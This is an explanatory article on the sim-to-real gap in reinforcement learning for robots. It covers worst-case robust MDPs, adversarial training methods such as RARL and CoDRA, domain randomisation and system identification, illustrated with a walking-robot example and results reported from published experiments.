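# The sim-to-real gap in reinforcement learning, and why robust policies often handle only one kind of disruption

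## What is the sim-to-real gap, and what makes a policy robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A program meant to control a robot does most of this learning in simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical system the program eventually controls. The term also refers to the resulting loss of performance. For example, a robot that walks steadily in simulation may fall over on a real floor. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train the program so that such differences do less harm.

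### States, actions and rewards

The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything those decisions act on. For a two-legged walking robot, the agent is the control software, and the environment includes the robot's own legs and motors as well as the floor and the wind. The environment's *state* at each moment includes the robot's joint angles, speed, tilt, and foot contact with the ground, along with anything else that affects what happens next. The agent receives an *observation* of that state from the sensors, usually an incomplete one, and picks an *action*, such as a target angle for every joint. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that might rise with forward speed and drop sharply after a fall.

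*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a controller that sends new joint targets 50 times a second to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 23 movable joints.

The *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A neural network usually computes these probabilities.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, puts all this into mathematics. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). These last give the chance that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, and they make up the *dynamics*. "Markov" means that the present state and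 action settle those chances, so that earlier history adds nothing. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. For a walker that acts 50 times a second, most of the weight falls on the next two seconds.

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This return depends on both the policy and the environment, so we write J(π; M) for the expected return of policy π in environment M. Training raises J(π; simulator), but the robot's owner cares about J(π; real world), and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that raising the first also raises the second.

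### Why robots learn in simulators, and what simulators get wrong

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and thousands of falls would wreck a real humanoid. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) write that most learning happens in simulators because real-world data are scarce and a bad action can do unacceptable damage. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that simulated robots run faster than real time, thousands of them at once, and that simulated experiments are repeatable in a way that physical ones are not. According to *Physical AI*, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 robot-arm movements for the DROID dataset, while an Nvidia project generated 780,000 simulated ones in 11 hours.

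The price is that a simulator only approximates the world. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the *reality gap*, the difference between the two environments, from the *performance gap*, which they define as |J(π; simulator) − J(π; real world)|. The reality gap exists whatever the policy. The performance gap depends on the policy too, and it can be small even when the simulator is poor. A perfect copy of reality is out of reach, they argue, and also unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences. (The definition has an oddity: a policy that falls over at once in both worlds has a performance gap of zero. A small gap is worth having only along with a high return.)

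The walker's simulator needs a mass for every limb and a friction value for the ground under each foot, and some of these quantities are hard to measure and change with wear. Even if the values are correct, the equations that use them are simplified. Simulators commonly treat limbs as perfectly rigid and a footfall as contact at a few points, whereas real materials deform under pressure and friction varies with sliding speed.

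Motors also contribute to the gap. In most simulators, a motor delivers its commanded torque instantly. A real motor lags, has slack in its gears, and weakens when the battery voltage drops, which happens under heavy load, when the robot needs the torque.

Many simulators also simplify sensor noise by adding bell-curve errors of constant size. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors vary with motion, temperature and lighting and carry over from one reading to the next. Delay also contributes to the gap. *Physical AI* divides it into perception, state estimation, policy computation, communication and motor response, and these delays add up when the stages run in sequence. At 50 decisions a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds, so a total delay of 40 milliseconds means that each action is based on a state two steps old.

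The robot's surroundings can also differ from the simulation. Somebody may bump into it, or it may have to cross a carpet or a ramp after training only on bare, level ground. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. Its readings may be identical in both places, but the same step leads to different results because the readings don't include friction. Rewards can differ too, since a simulated reward may depend on exact collision data that no real sensor supplies. This matters if the robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator.

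A policy can also score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. If simulated contact returns slightly more energy than it absorbs, training may settle on a gait that depends on the extra energy, and that gait will fail on a real floor. Small errors then grow, because one misplaced foot puts the robot in a state that training rarely covered, where its next action is likely to be worse.

### One step of the disrupted loop

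*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test suite of the same name, combines these problems in a single model, the "Disrupted-MDP". The model starts with the *nominal* environment, the undisturbed one for which the designer built the policy, with dynamics P⁰ and reward function r⁰, and adds "disruptors" around it. Suppose the walker is leaning forward by four degrees. One time step runs as follows.

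1. The environment produces the true state sₜ, which includes the four-degree lean, and the true reward rₜ.
2. An observation-disruptor turns the state into s̃ₜ and the reward into r̃ₜ. A badly mounted tilt sensor, for instance, reports two degrees.
3. The policy draws an action aₜ from π(· | s̃ₜ). The action suits a lean of two degrees.
4. An action-disruptor turns aₜ into ãₜ. A worn motor delivers 85 per cent of the commanded torque.
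5. The environment responds, but with dynamics P and reward function r in place of P⁰ and r⁰, because an environment-disruptor has put wet tiles where the simulator had a dry floor. The next state comes from P(· | sₜ, ãₜ) and the next reward from r(sₜ, ãₜ).

In the last line, what happens next depends on the true lean and the torque actually delivered, neither of which the policy has access to. The faulty sensor affects the physical system only through the action.

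Corrupting the reward, by contrast, can change a policy's behaviour only during training. Gu and colleagues evaluate a policy by its true rewards, and the agent uses the corrupted reward r̃ₜ only to update its policy. A finished policy does not take the reward as an input.

Delay and task changes fit this scheme awkwardly. Gu and colleagues mention delay among the causes of faulty observations, but their action-disruptor depends only on the current action, so it cannot represent a motor that executes the command from two steps ago. Changing the task, for example by moving the goal, can alter the observations, the dynamics and the reward together. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, therefore give timing and task their own categories, making six *entry points*, or places in the loop where a disruption can act.

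| Entry point | What departs from the nominal environment | Example in the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The information that reaches the policy | The tilt sensor reads two degrees low |
| Action | The command, on its way from the policy to the body | A motor delivers 85 per cent of the torque |
| Dynamics | The response to a given command | Wet tiles, a heavier battery, a shove |
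| Reward | The score from which the agent learns | A collision goes unregistered and costs nothing |
| Timing | When observations arrive and actions take effect | Commands take effect 40 milliseconds late |
| Task | The goal or the scene | The doorway that the robot should reach has moved |

The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. The table lists a motor at 85 per cent strength as an action disruption, but we could equally say that the dynamics have changed from P(s′ | s, a) to P(s′ | s, 0.85a), since the robot moves identically under both descriptions. *Physical AI* classifies motor errors as dynamics disruptions, while Da and colleagues classify delays in the mechanical parts as action disruptions.

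### Chance and ignorance

Disruptions that enter at the same place can behave differently over time. For example, one tilt sensor might have a random error of about a degree, independent at each reading, while another has a fixed error that nobody knows about and always reads one degree low. If the robot stands still and averages 25 readings, which takes half a second, the random error shrinks to about a fifth of a degree, because the error of an average of independent readings falls with the square root of their number. The fixed error stays at one degree however long the robot waits.

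The same applies to floor friction, for example when the coefficient can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If the simulator draws a new value at every step, each long walk contains about the same mixture of firm and slippery footfalls. If it draws one value for the whole walk, some walks take place entirely on a floor almost as slippery as ice. The range and average of the friction are the same in both cases, but a gait that works on the mixture may fail when the whole floor is slippery.

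Noise with known probabilities can be included in P, so the problem remains an ordinary MDP with one expected return to maximise. An unknown friction value instead creates a family of MDPs, one for each possible value, and the policy has a different expected return in each. The *uncertainty set* is the family that a designer wants to protect against. "The best policy" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to weigh the members of this set against one another. A few steps on a floor provide evidence about its friction, whereas past draws of independent noise don't help predict the next one.

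Many real disruptions fall between these two kinds. *Physical AI* contrasts an object's mass, which stays constant throughout a trial, with sensor noise, which changes at every reading, and with motor response, which drifts slowly as parts warm up and wear. Gu and colleagues also allow for an adversary that picks the perturbation, within set limits, to make the agent fail. That case fits neither kind well because the disruption depends on the policy's weaknesses.

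### Robustness and adaptation

A walker that must cope with both snow and dry ground could take short, flat-footed steps everywhere. This is robustness in the strict sense, where one fixed policy performs acceptably across the whole uncertainty set. The walker could instead stride normally until a foot slides, infer that the ground is slick, and shorten its steps. This is adaptation, where behaviour changes with experience. The robust walker is needlessly slow on dry ground. The adaptive one needs evidence before it can adjust, and the first slide may make it fall.

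Robustness and adaptation are harder to tell apart when the network has a memory. A policy whose weights never change may still carry a record of its last few steps, and so act differently after a slide than before it. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts this as adaptation when the policy uses its experience of the new conditions to change what it does. The paper also distinguishes a change between training and use from a change during use. A floor may differ from the simulator's at the very first step, or it may turn wet halfway across the room. The difference matters little to a policy without memory, but an adaptive policy has to discard what it has just learned when the floor changes partway.

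A claim that a policy is robust therefore needs to specify the disruption, its range of severity and the measure of success. A walking robot might keep 90% of its return on every floor with a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0, but still fall when its commands arrive 40 milliseconds late. The choice of measure matters too. Gu and colleagues list several, including average and worst-case performance when the environment shifts, and a policy can perform well on average while failing badly on one particular floor.

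### The claim about narrow robustness

Gu and colleagues write that robust policies often address one specific type of uncertainty, and that researchers test them in "distinct, one-off environments" that can be narrow or over-fitted to the algorithm. They think this narrow design partly explains why such policies remain vulnerable in the real world.

Chen and colleagues write that methods are hard to compare because they are tested in different environments, and that their performance elsewhere is poorly understood. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark built on robotic piano playing, describes the robustness tests in algorithm papers and general benchmarks as typically one-off, with protocols specific to the task and the method. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue that even when randomness is the only disruption, a program that withstands "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes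 repeats the previous command, may still fail under another kind of uncertainty. Wibowo and colleagues object that authors often call a method robust to "distributional shift" in general after trying only a few particular changes.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi co-wrote both *Robust Gymnasium* and *RobustRLlib*, and every one of these papers offers a benchmark or a taxonomy that the alleged shortcoming would justify. The criticism may well be right, but remarks in introductions can't replace a count of what methods target and how researchers test them.

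It also conflates what a method was designed to handle, what it can handle, and how well it has been tested. A method designed against one disruption may protect against others by luck. A walker that has learned to recover from shoves might also cope with a slippery floor, since both throw it off balance, and in that case its narrow design would do little harm. A method designed for a wider range of disruptions might have been tested on only one simulated robot. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to train a policy against one disruption and then test it against the others.

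## How does training for the worst case guard against changed dynamics?

A designer who doesn't know how slippery the floor will be can train the policy for the worst floor that seems possible. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form. They were addressing a problem in statistics rather than robotics. The transition probabilities in an MDP are usually estimated from a limited record of past transitions, and the best policy for the estimates can do badly when the true probabilities are slightly different.

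Their model, the *robust MDP*, replaces the single dynamics P with an uncertainty set 𝒫 and judges a policy by its lowest return over that set:

maximise over π the value of [ minimum over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P) ]

This max-min objective is often described as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the most harmful dynamics in 𝒫. The adversary is only a device for calculating the worst case. The policy's average return is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value in every environment in 𝒫, but the guarantee doesn't cover environments outside 𝒫.

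### Two gaits

Suppose a robot earns an undiscounted reward on every step until it falls. If it falls with probability p at each step, it takes 1/p steps on average, so its expected total reward is the reward per step divided by p. The robot has a fast gait and a slow one.

| Gait | Reward per step | Nominal fall probability | Nominal total | Highest fall probability | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
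| Fast | 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.04 | 175 | 0.05 | 140 |

The fast gait is better if the nominal probabilities are right, but the slow gait has the better worst case, so the robust choice is to walk slowly. If the nominal model is correct, walking slowly earns 25 fewer points than walking fast. The slow gait has the better worst case only because the fast gait's fall probability can exceed 10/140, or about 0.071.

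With many states, the totals no longer come from a single division. The usual tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the best expected return from that state onwards:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

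Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state probabilities that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. We can solve the equation by starting with a guess such as V = 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new V, and repeating. The technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

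In the example with two gaits, the upright state has value V and the fallen state has value zero. The equation becomes V = max(10 + 0.90V, 7 + 0.95V), with the fast gait as the first term and the slow gait as the second. V is zero in the first round, so the fast gait has the higher value, 10 against 7. It stays ahead for nine rounds. By then V has passed 60, and the slow gait's extra 0.05 chance of staying upright is worth more than the three points of immediate reward it gives up. The slow gait is ahead from the tenth round, and V climbs towards 140.

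Training for the worst case does not guard against a faulty sensor. The equation gives the best action for each state s assuming the robot knows it is in s, and the fall probabilities in the table are for a robot that reads its tilt correctly. If the sensor reads two degrees low, the robot may fall more often than the probabilities in either column, and the guarantee of 140 no longer holds. The designer could measure fall rates with the broken sensor and widen the set to include them, but would have to foresee the fault, and the resulting policy would still treat every reading as correct.

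### Choosing the worst case separately in each state

The robust Bellman equation finds a separate minimum for every state and action. This is correct only if all these worst cases can occur together. Iyengar calls this property *rectangularity*. In a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary can combine any member of 𝒫(s, a) with any member of 𝒫(s′, a′), just as any horizontal coordinate in a rectangle can go with any vertical one. This version is usually called (s, a)-rectangularity.

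Letting the adversary choose the dynamics in each state independently makes the problem solvable, because the designer can also choose an action in each state independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), shows that for a fixed policy the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. The adversary's "actions" in this MDP are the next-state probabilities. For a general set of possible dynamics, computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm handles every large case in reasonable time. The proof in the notes shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

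Rectangular sets make the worst case overly pessimistic. Suppose a robot walks to a wall and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, and that it falls with probability 0.10 when walking against the wind and 0.02 when walking with it. Whichever way the wind blows, the robot walks against it once and with it once, so it gets back without falling with probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. A rectangular set allows the wind to turn round when the robot does, so the robot can face the wind in both directions, and the worst-case probability drops to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Like the wind's direction, floor friction, limb mass and motor strength are each a single unknown number that affects many states at once, so a rectangular set describes a simulator's typical errors poorly.

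The extra pessimism comes from treating the states as unrelated. The adversary can also change the dynamics from moment to moment, while a real robot's mass stays constant, but Iyengar shows that this freedom makes no difference against a policy that follows the same rule at every visit to a state. One fixed choice of dynamics for each state and action can do as much damage to such a policy as a fresh choice every time.

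Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning about the environment while acting in it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, which we can picture as a robot choosing between two doors, one door always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The robot returns to the doors every second step, and the uncertainty set contains exactly two environments, one for each position of the reward. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees a return of 2.37 if γ is 0.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see whether it gets the reward, and use the right door from then on, which guarantees 4.29. An (s, a)-rectangular set would have to include an environment where both doors lead to nothing, so the guarantee would be zero with or without memory.

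Several researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions that keep the problem solvable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied *s-rectangular* sets, where the adversary still chooses separately for each state but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked, as when a patch of ice affects both gaits. They showed that an efficient algorithm still exists, although the best policy may now have to pick its actions at random, as with the coin toss. They also proved that finding the best robust policy is NP-hard for fully general sets.

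Linking the actions within a state doesn't account for the wind, which affects transitions in different states together. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, allow all the transition probabilities to depend on a small number of shared factors. If each factor can vary independently of the others, the best robust policy can again be computed efficiently, and it doesn't need to choose actions at random. This comes closer to modeling a shared physical cause such as friction, but the factors must combine linearly, and the effects of friction may not. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two ideas for cases where transitions are related across only some of the states.

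### How large the set should be

A set that is too small leaves out the real environment, and one that is too large leads to needless caution. Iyengar's answer is to use a confidence region, the range of probabilities that the data cannot rule out. Suppose the estimate p̂ comes from n recorded uses of action a in state s. The set then contains every p for which

Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ t

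The left-hand side is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far p is from p̂. The limit t comes from a standard statistical table and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, it is about 1.92/n.

Applied to the gaits, this formula puts the upper limit for the fast gait at 0.10 if the estimate of 0.05 comes from about 93 steps. The slow gait's limit of 0.05 corresponds to nearly 1,600 steps. So the table of gaits could describe a robot whose fast gait has hardly been tried, and the robust policy avoids it partly for that reason. (The approximation is rough at 93 steps, which would include only about five falls.)

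Learning methods often use one radius for every state and action instead. A popular measure is the total variation distance, where the radius ρ is the amount of probability that the adversary may move from good outcomes to bad ones. A radius of 0.05 for both gaits raises the fall probabilities to 0.10 and 0.09. The worst-case totals are then 100 and 78, and the fast gait wins again. No common radius makes the slow gait the robust choice in this example. A designer who uses a single radius can overlook that some actions are much less well understood than others.

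Iyengar tested the relative-entropy sets on randomly generated stopping problems, where the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or take a penalty and continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy, while its value on the estimated model was about 15% lower. The two policies differed in only a few states. The worst case was calculated over the same set used to compute the robust policy, so we can't tell from this result whether a real system would stay inside that set.

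The extra computation is modest. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reduce each inner minimum to a search over a single number and conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's timings, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, though the code was preliminary.

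A bigger problem for sim-to-real transfer is that a confidence region assumes the data come from the environment where the policy will be used. Wiesemann and colleagues make the same assumption when they guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that a policy will achieve its calculated worst-case performance. A million extra steps in a simulator shrink the region around the *simulator's* fall probability. If the simulated floor has the wrong friction, the region shrinks around the wrong probability. The radius then has to come from measurements on the real robot or from somebody's judgement about how wrong the simulator is.

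### Worst-case updates from recorded data

Solving the robust Bellman equation also requires a list of states and their transition probabilities. A walking robot has a continuous range of postures, and its simulator produces sampled next states rather than probabilities. In a small problem, we could reset the simulator to every state, try each action many times, and run robust value iteration on the observed frequencies. In a large problem, a neural network has to replace the table of values, but the equation takes a minimum over dynamics from which we have no samples.

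Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, solve this with a method called robust fitted Q-iteration, or RFQI. It learns from a fixed set of transitions recorded in the nominal environment. They use total variation sets and assume that there is a "fail state", such as a robot lying on the floor, which earns nothing for ever. The worst case can then be rewritten:

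min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over η of ( E[ min(V(s′), η) ] − ρη )

The average E on the right uses only the nominal dynamics, so we cap the value of each recorded next state at η, take the average, and subtract ρη. The highest result over all choices of η is exactly the worst-case value. We can check this on the slow gait, where the upright state is worth 140, the nominal chance of staying upright is 0.96, and ρ is 0.01. With a cap of 140, the right-hand side is 0.96 × 140 − 0.01 × 140 = 133, which equals the worst-case value, 0.95 × 140.

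Finding a separate cap for every state and action would be hopeless in a large problem, so RFQI trains one network to output the cap and another to output Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the cap network to the recorded transitions, using the current values.
2. For each transition, compute a cautious target: the reward plus γ times the capped value of the next state, less ρ times the cap.
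3. Fit the Q network to these targets by least squares.

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the resulting policy comes close to the best robust one, given enough data and sufficiently flexible networks. The data must also cover the states and actions that any policy might reach in the nominal environment, so a recording of one cautious walker wouldn't be enough.

In tests on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 20 training runs per setting, RFQI kept more of its reward than non-robust methods when the strength of the cart's push or the stiffness of the hopper's leg joint changed. It also did better when the cart's actions were randomly altered. RFQI was designed for uncertain dynamics, but an altered action, like the walking robot's weak motor, can equally be described as a change in the dynamics.

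### A second learner as the adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, take a more direct approach and train the adversary as a neural network. Their method, RARL, relies on the idea that errors in the dynamics often act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, has the same effect as a force on the foot that opposes its motion. The designer can therefore let a second learner push the robot instead of listing every way masses and surfaces might differ.

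Training works as follows.

1. Both networks start with random weights. At every time step both receive the current state. The *protagonist*, which is the policy that the designer wants, chooses the motor commands. The adversary chooses a force, up to a fixed limit, at points on the body selected in advance. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it pushes the feet.
2. The simulator computes the next state from both choices. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.
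3. With the adversary's weights frozen, the protagonist practises against it for a set number of updates. Pinto and colleagues use TRPO for this, an ordinary learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.
4. The protagonist's weights are then frozen while the adversary learns to exploit its current weaknesses.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, for 500 iterations on most tasks.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that faces one fixed opponent can simply memorise its habits. (Other researchers train against a whole population of adversaries for the same reason.)

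The limit on the force plays the same role as the radius ρ. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary training, while a very high limit lets the adversary make the task impossible. We can also see RARL as an approximate way to solve a robust MDP, since each permitted force gives slightly different dynamics and the adversary picks a force separately in each state. This separate choice makes RARL pessimistic in the same way as the wind that turns with the robot. Unlike the exact methods, RARL has no guarantee, because the adversary's network may not find the most harmful force and the policy's network may not find the best response to it.

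Pinto and colleagues trained 50 RARL policies per task with different random starts and compared them with TRPO alone. Even without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner (5,444 against 5,093), and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418). It scored slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358), and both methods reached the maximum of 1,000 on an inverted pendulum. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or the floor's friction after training, RARL's rewards generally fell less than TRPO's. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, this also held for most combinations of the two changes. All the tests were in simulation.

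The forces the adversary learned help explain why training against pushes can prepare a policy for a different floor. While the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed it to counteract gravity and reduce friction, which has much the same effect as a slippery floor. This supports the idea behind RARL for any disruption that a push can imitate. A push can't imitate a misread joint angle, because it changes the robot's motion but not the accuracy of its sensors.

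### Keeping the adversary in check

Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces make learning unstable. Lee and Lee (2026) explain in *Taming the Adversary* that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, and that rewarding it for any harm encourages it to push as hard as it can. The protagonist then spends its training being knocked over and may end up worse than an ordinary policy, even when nothing disturbs it.

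Their remedy, CoDRA, changes what the adversary maximises. They work with costs, such as a penalty for tilting, instead of rewards, and score both players on a *cost-to-disturbance ratio*:

accumulated cost / accumulated squared force

The controller is trained to lower this ratio and the adversary to raise it. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. In practice the algorithm uses the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. A small change in the adversary's behaviour then helps it only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force. Taking the logarithm changes the size of the controller's update but not its direction. Because the ratio already penalises large forces, nobody has to add a separate penalty and tune its weight.

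Lee and Lee compared the methods on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs each and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, as the base. After training, they removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways push or changed the masses. On a double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every strength of push. At a strength of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, and the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison. CoDRA was also best in eight of the nine combinations of masses, but with a heavy upper link on a light lower one, its cost was nearly four times that of the best method.

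On the easier single pendulum, RARL had a lower cost than CoDRA with no disturbance (0.59 against 1.91) and under the strongest push (28.5 against 34.1), but a higher cost in the worst mass setting (21.9 against 16.7). Plain DDPG, which had no adversary, came close to RARL on these three summary measures, with costs of 0.61, 28.8 and 19.4. A learned adversary made little difference on this task, so CoDRA had little to correct.

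Lee and Lee also ran a control that the original RARL experiments lacked, in which random pushes replaced the learned ones. On the double pendulum, training with random pushes beat RARL at every push strength up to 2 and in most of the mass settings, though it was still well behind CoDRA under pushes. Some of the benefit credited to a learned adversary may therefore come from training with any pushes at all. On the single pendulum, however, random pushes gave the worst result of all seven methods when the masses changed, with a cost of 39.2, about twice that of a policy trained without pushes.

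## How does randomising the simulator help a policy transfer to a real robot?

One of the most popular ways to move a policy from a simulator to a robot is *domain randomisation*, which means training the policy in many simulators that differ at random, for example in friction or lighting. If the variety is wide enough, the real world may be close to conditions the policy was trained in. Lee and Lee used a small version of this method when they replaced their learned adversary with random pushes.

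### Average return instead of worst return

The basic algorithm is short.

1. The designer picks the simulator parameters to vary and a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, which is one attempt at the task, the program draws a value for every parameter and sets up the simulator with them.
3. The policy acts in that simulator until the episode ends.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO updates the policy, and the next episode starts with fresh values.

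If μ stands for one set of drawn values, the objective is:

maximise over π the average of J(π; M_μ) over random draws of μ

A robust MDP replaces the average in this formula with the minimum. The minimum depends only on which environments are in the set, while the average also depends on how often each one is sampled.

Suppose the same two gaits are used on only two floors. On the nominal floor, the fast gait earns 200 and the slow gait 175. On a slippery floor, the fast gait earns 100 and the slow gait 140. Worst-case training picks the slow gait however rare the slippery floor is. Domain randomisation picks the fast gait as long as fewer than about 38% of episodes use the slippery floor. If one in four episodes uses it, the fast gait averages 175 and the slow gait about 166.

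Training for average performance across randomised simulators avoids some of the problems of worst-case training. It does not require training an adversary. Values such as friction are drawn once per episode and stay fixed at every step, so the simulator never produces a wind that turns whenever the robot does. Designers can also randomise anything the simulator can represent, including sensor noise and delay, which the robust Bellman equation leaves out.

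### Random pictures, then random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision, without reinforcement learning, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. The training images were all simulated, with deliberately unrealistic surfaces covered in random plain colours, gradients and checker patterns. They also varied the lights and the camera position, and put zero to ten other objects on the table.

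The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm that used the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The network's accuracy fell when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

In the same experiments, leaving other objects out of training made the network less accurate when the real table had them. Its average error was then 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. When the real table had no other objects, the two networks were about equally accurate. The objects in training didn't have to match the real ones. After training among geometric shapes, a robot could pick a tin of Spam out from among other groceries in 9 of 10 trials.

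Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, some of them widely. Each arm segment could weigh from a quarter to four times its normal mass, and joint damping could vary a hundredfold. They drew most values once per episode, but sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. Training used about 100 million samples, which would have taken a real arm more than 46 days of continuous pushing to collect.

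The policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory, so it could gather information about the puck and the arm as it pushed. On the real arm it succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A policy with neither memory nor randomisation failed all 10 of its trials. A policy with randomisation but no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, which is too few to say with confidence how much the memory helped.

Peng and colleagues then retrained the LSTM policy with one factor held fixed at a time.

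| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 89% | 28 |
| Arm masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The two largest drops came from factors outside the dynamics in the narrow sense. A policy trained with widely varying masses and friction but perfect sensors failed in three out of four real trials. In this experiment at least, varying the physics did little to make up for the lack of variation in the observations.

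### Making the simulator more accurate

Randomisation works around the simulator's errors. An alternative is to correct them through *system identification*, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator until it behaves the same way. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) combined the two methods on Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors.

Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart and weighed the pieces. They also replaced two of the simulator's assumptions. The first, from the standard motor model, was that torque rises in proportion to current. In a real motor the torque levels off, and the real robot often sank to its feet under a controller that worked in simulation. The second was that sensor readings arrive instantly. They measured a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds between a command from the main computer and the sensor's report of its effect,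 and reproduced it by storing past observations and giving the policy an old one.

They also randomised ten quantities, including mass, motor strength, battery voltage, delay and tilt-sensor error, and shoved the simulated robot every 1.2 seconds.

To find out which of these measures mattered, they trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers: one in the original simulator, one in the original simulator with random shoves, and one in the improved simulator with random shoves. They picked the three controllers with the best simulated return in each group and ran each one three times on the robot. All three groups did well in simulation, but only the controllers from the improved simulator did comparably well on the robot, because random shoves couldn't make up for the original simulator's bad motor model and missing delays.

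Randomisation helped when the simulator was good. The most successful controllers were trained with randomisation and observed only the body's tilt and rotation, not the motor angles. All nine of their runs covered more than three metres without a fall. But in simulated tests across the whole range of conditions, randomised controllers had returns that varied less but were also lower on average. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend randomisation only where it is necessary.

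Two other experiments also suggest that transfer depends on an accurate motor model. In a simulated test in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), researchers trained a Minitaur policy with the simpler motor model and 25 randomised parameters. When they switched to the more accurate model, the robot tended to sink to the ground. No setting of the 25 parameters could turn the simpler motor equation into the more accurate one. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), a real legged robot couldn't take a single step without falling after training with an ideal motor model. A conventional model did no better, even after more than a week of tuning. The researchers succeeded with a neural network that had learned the motors' behaviour from recorded data.

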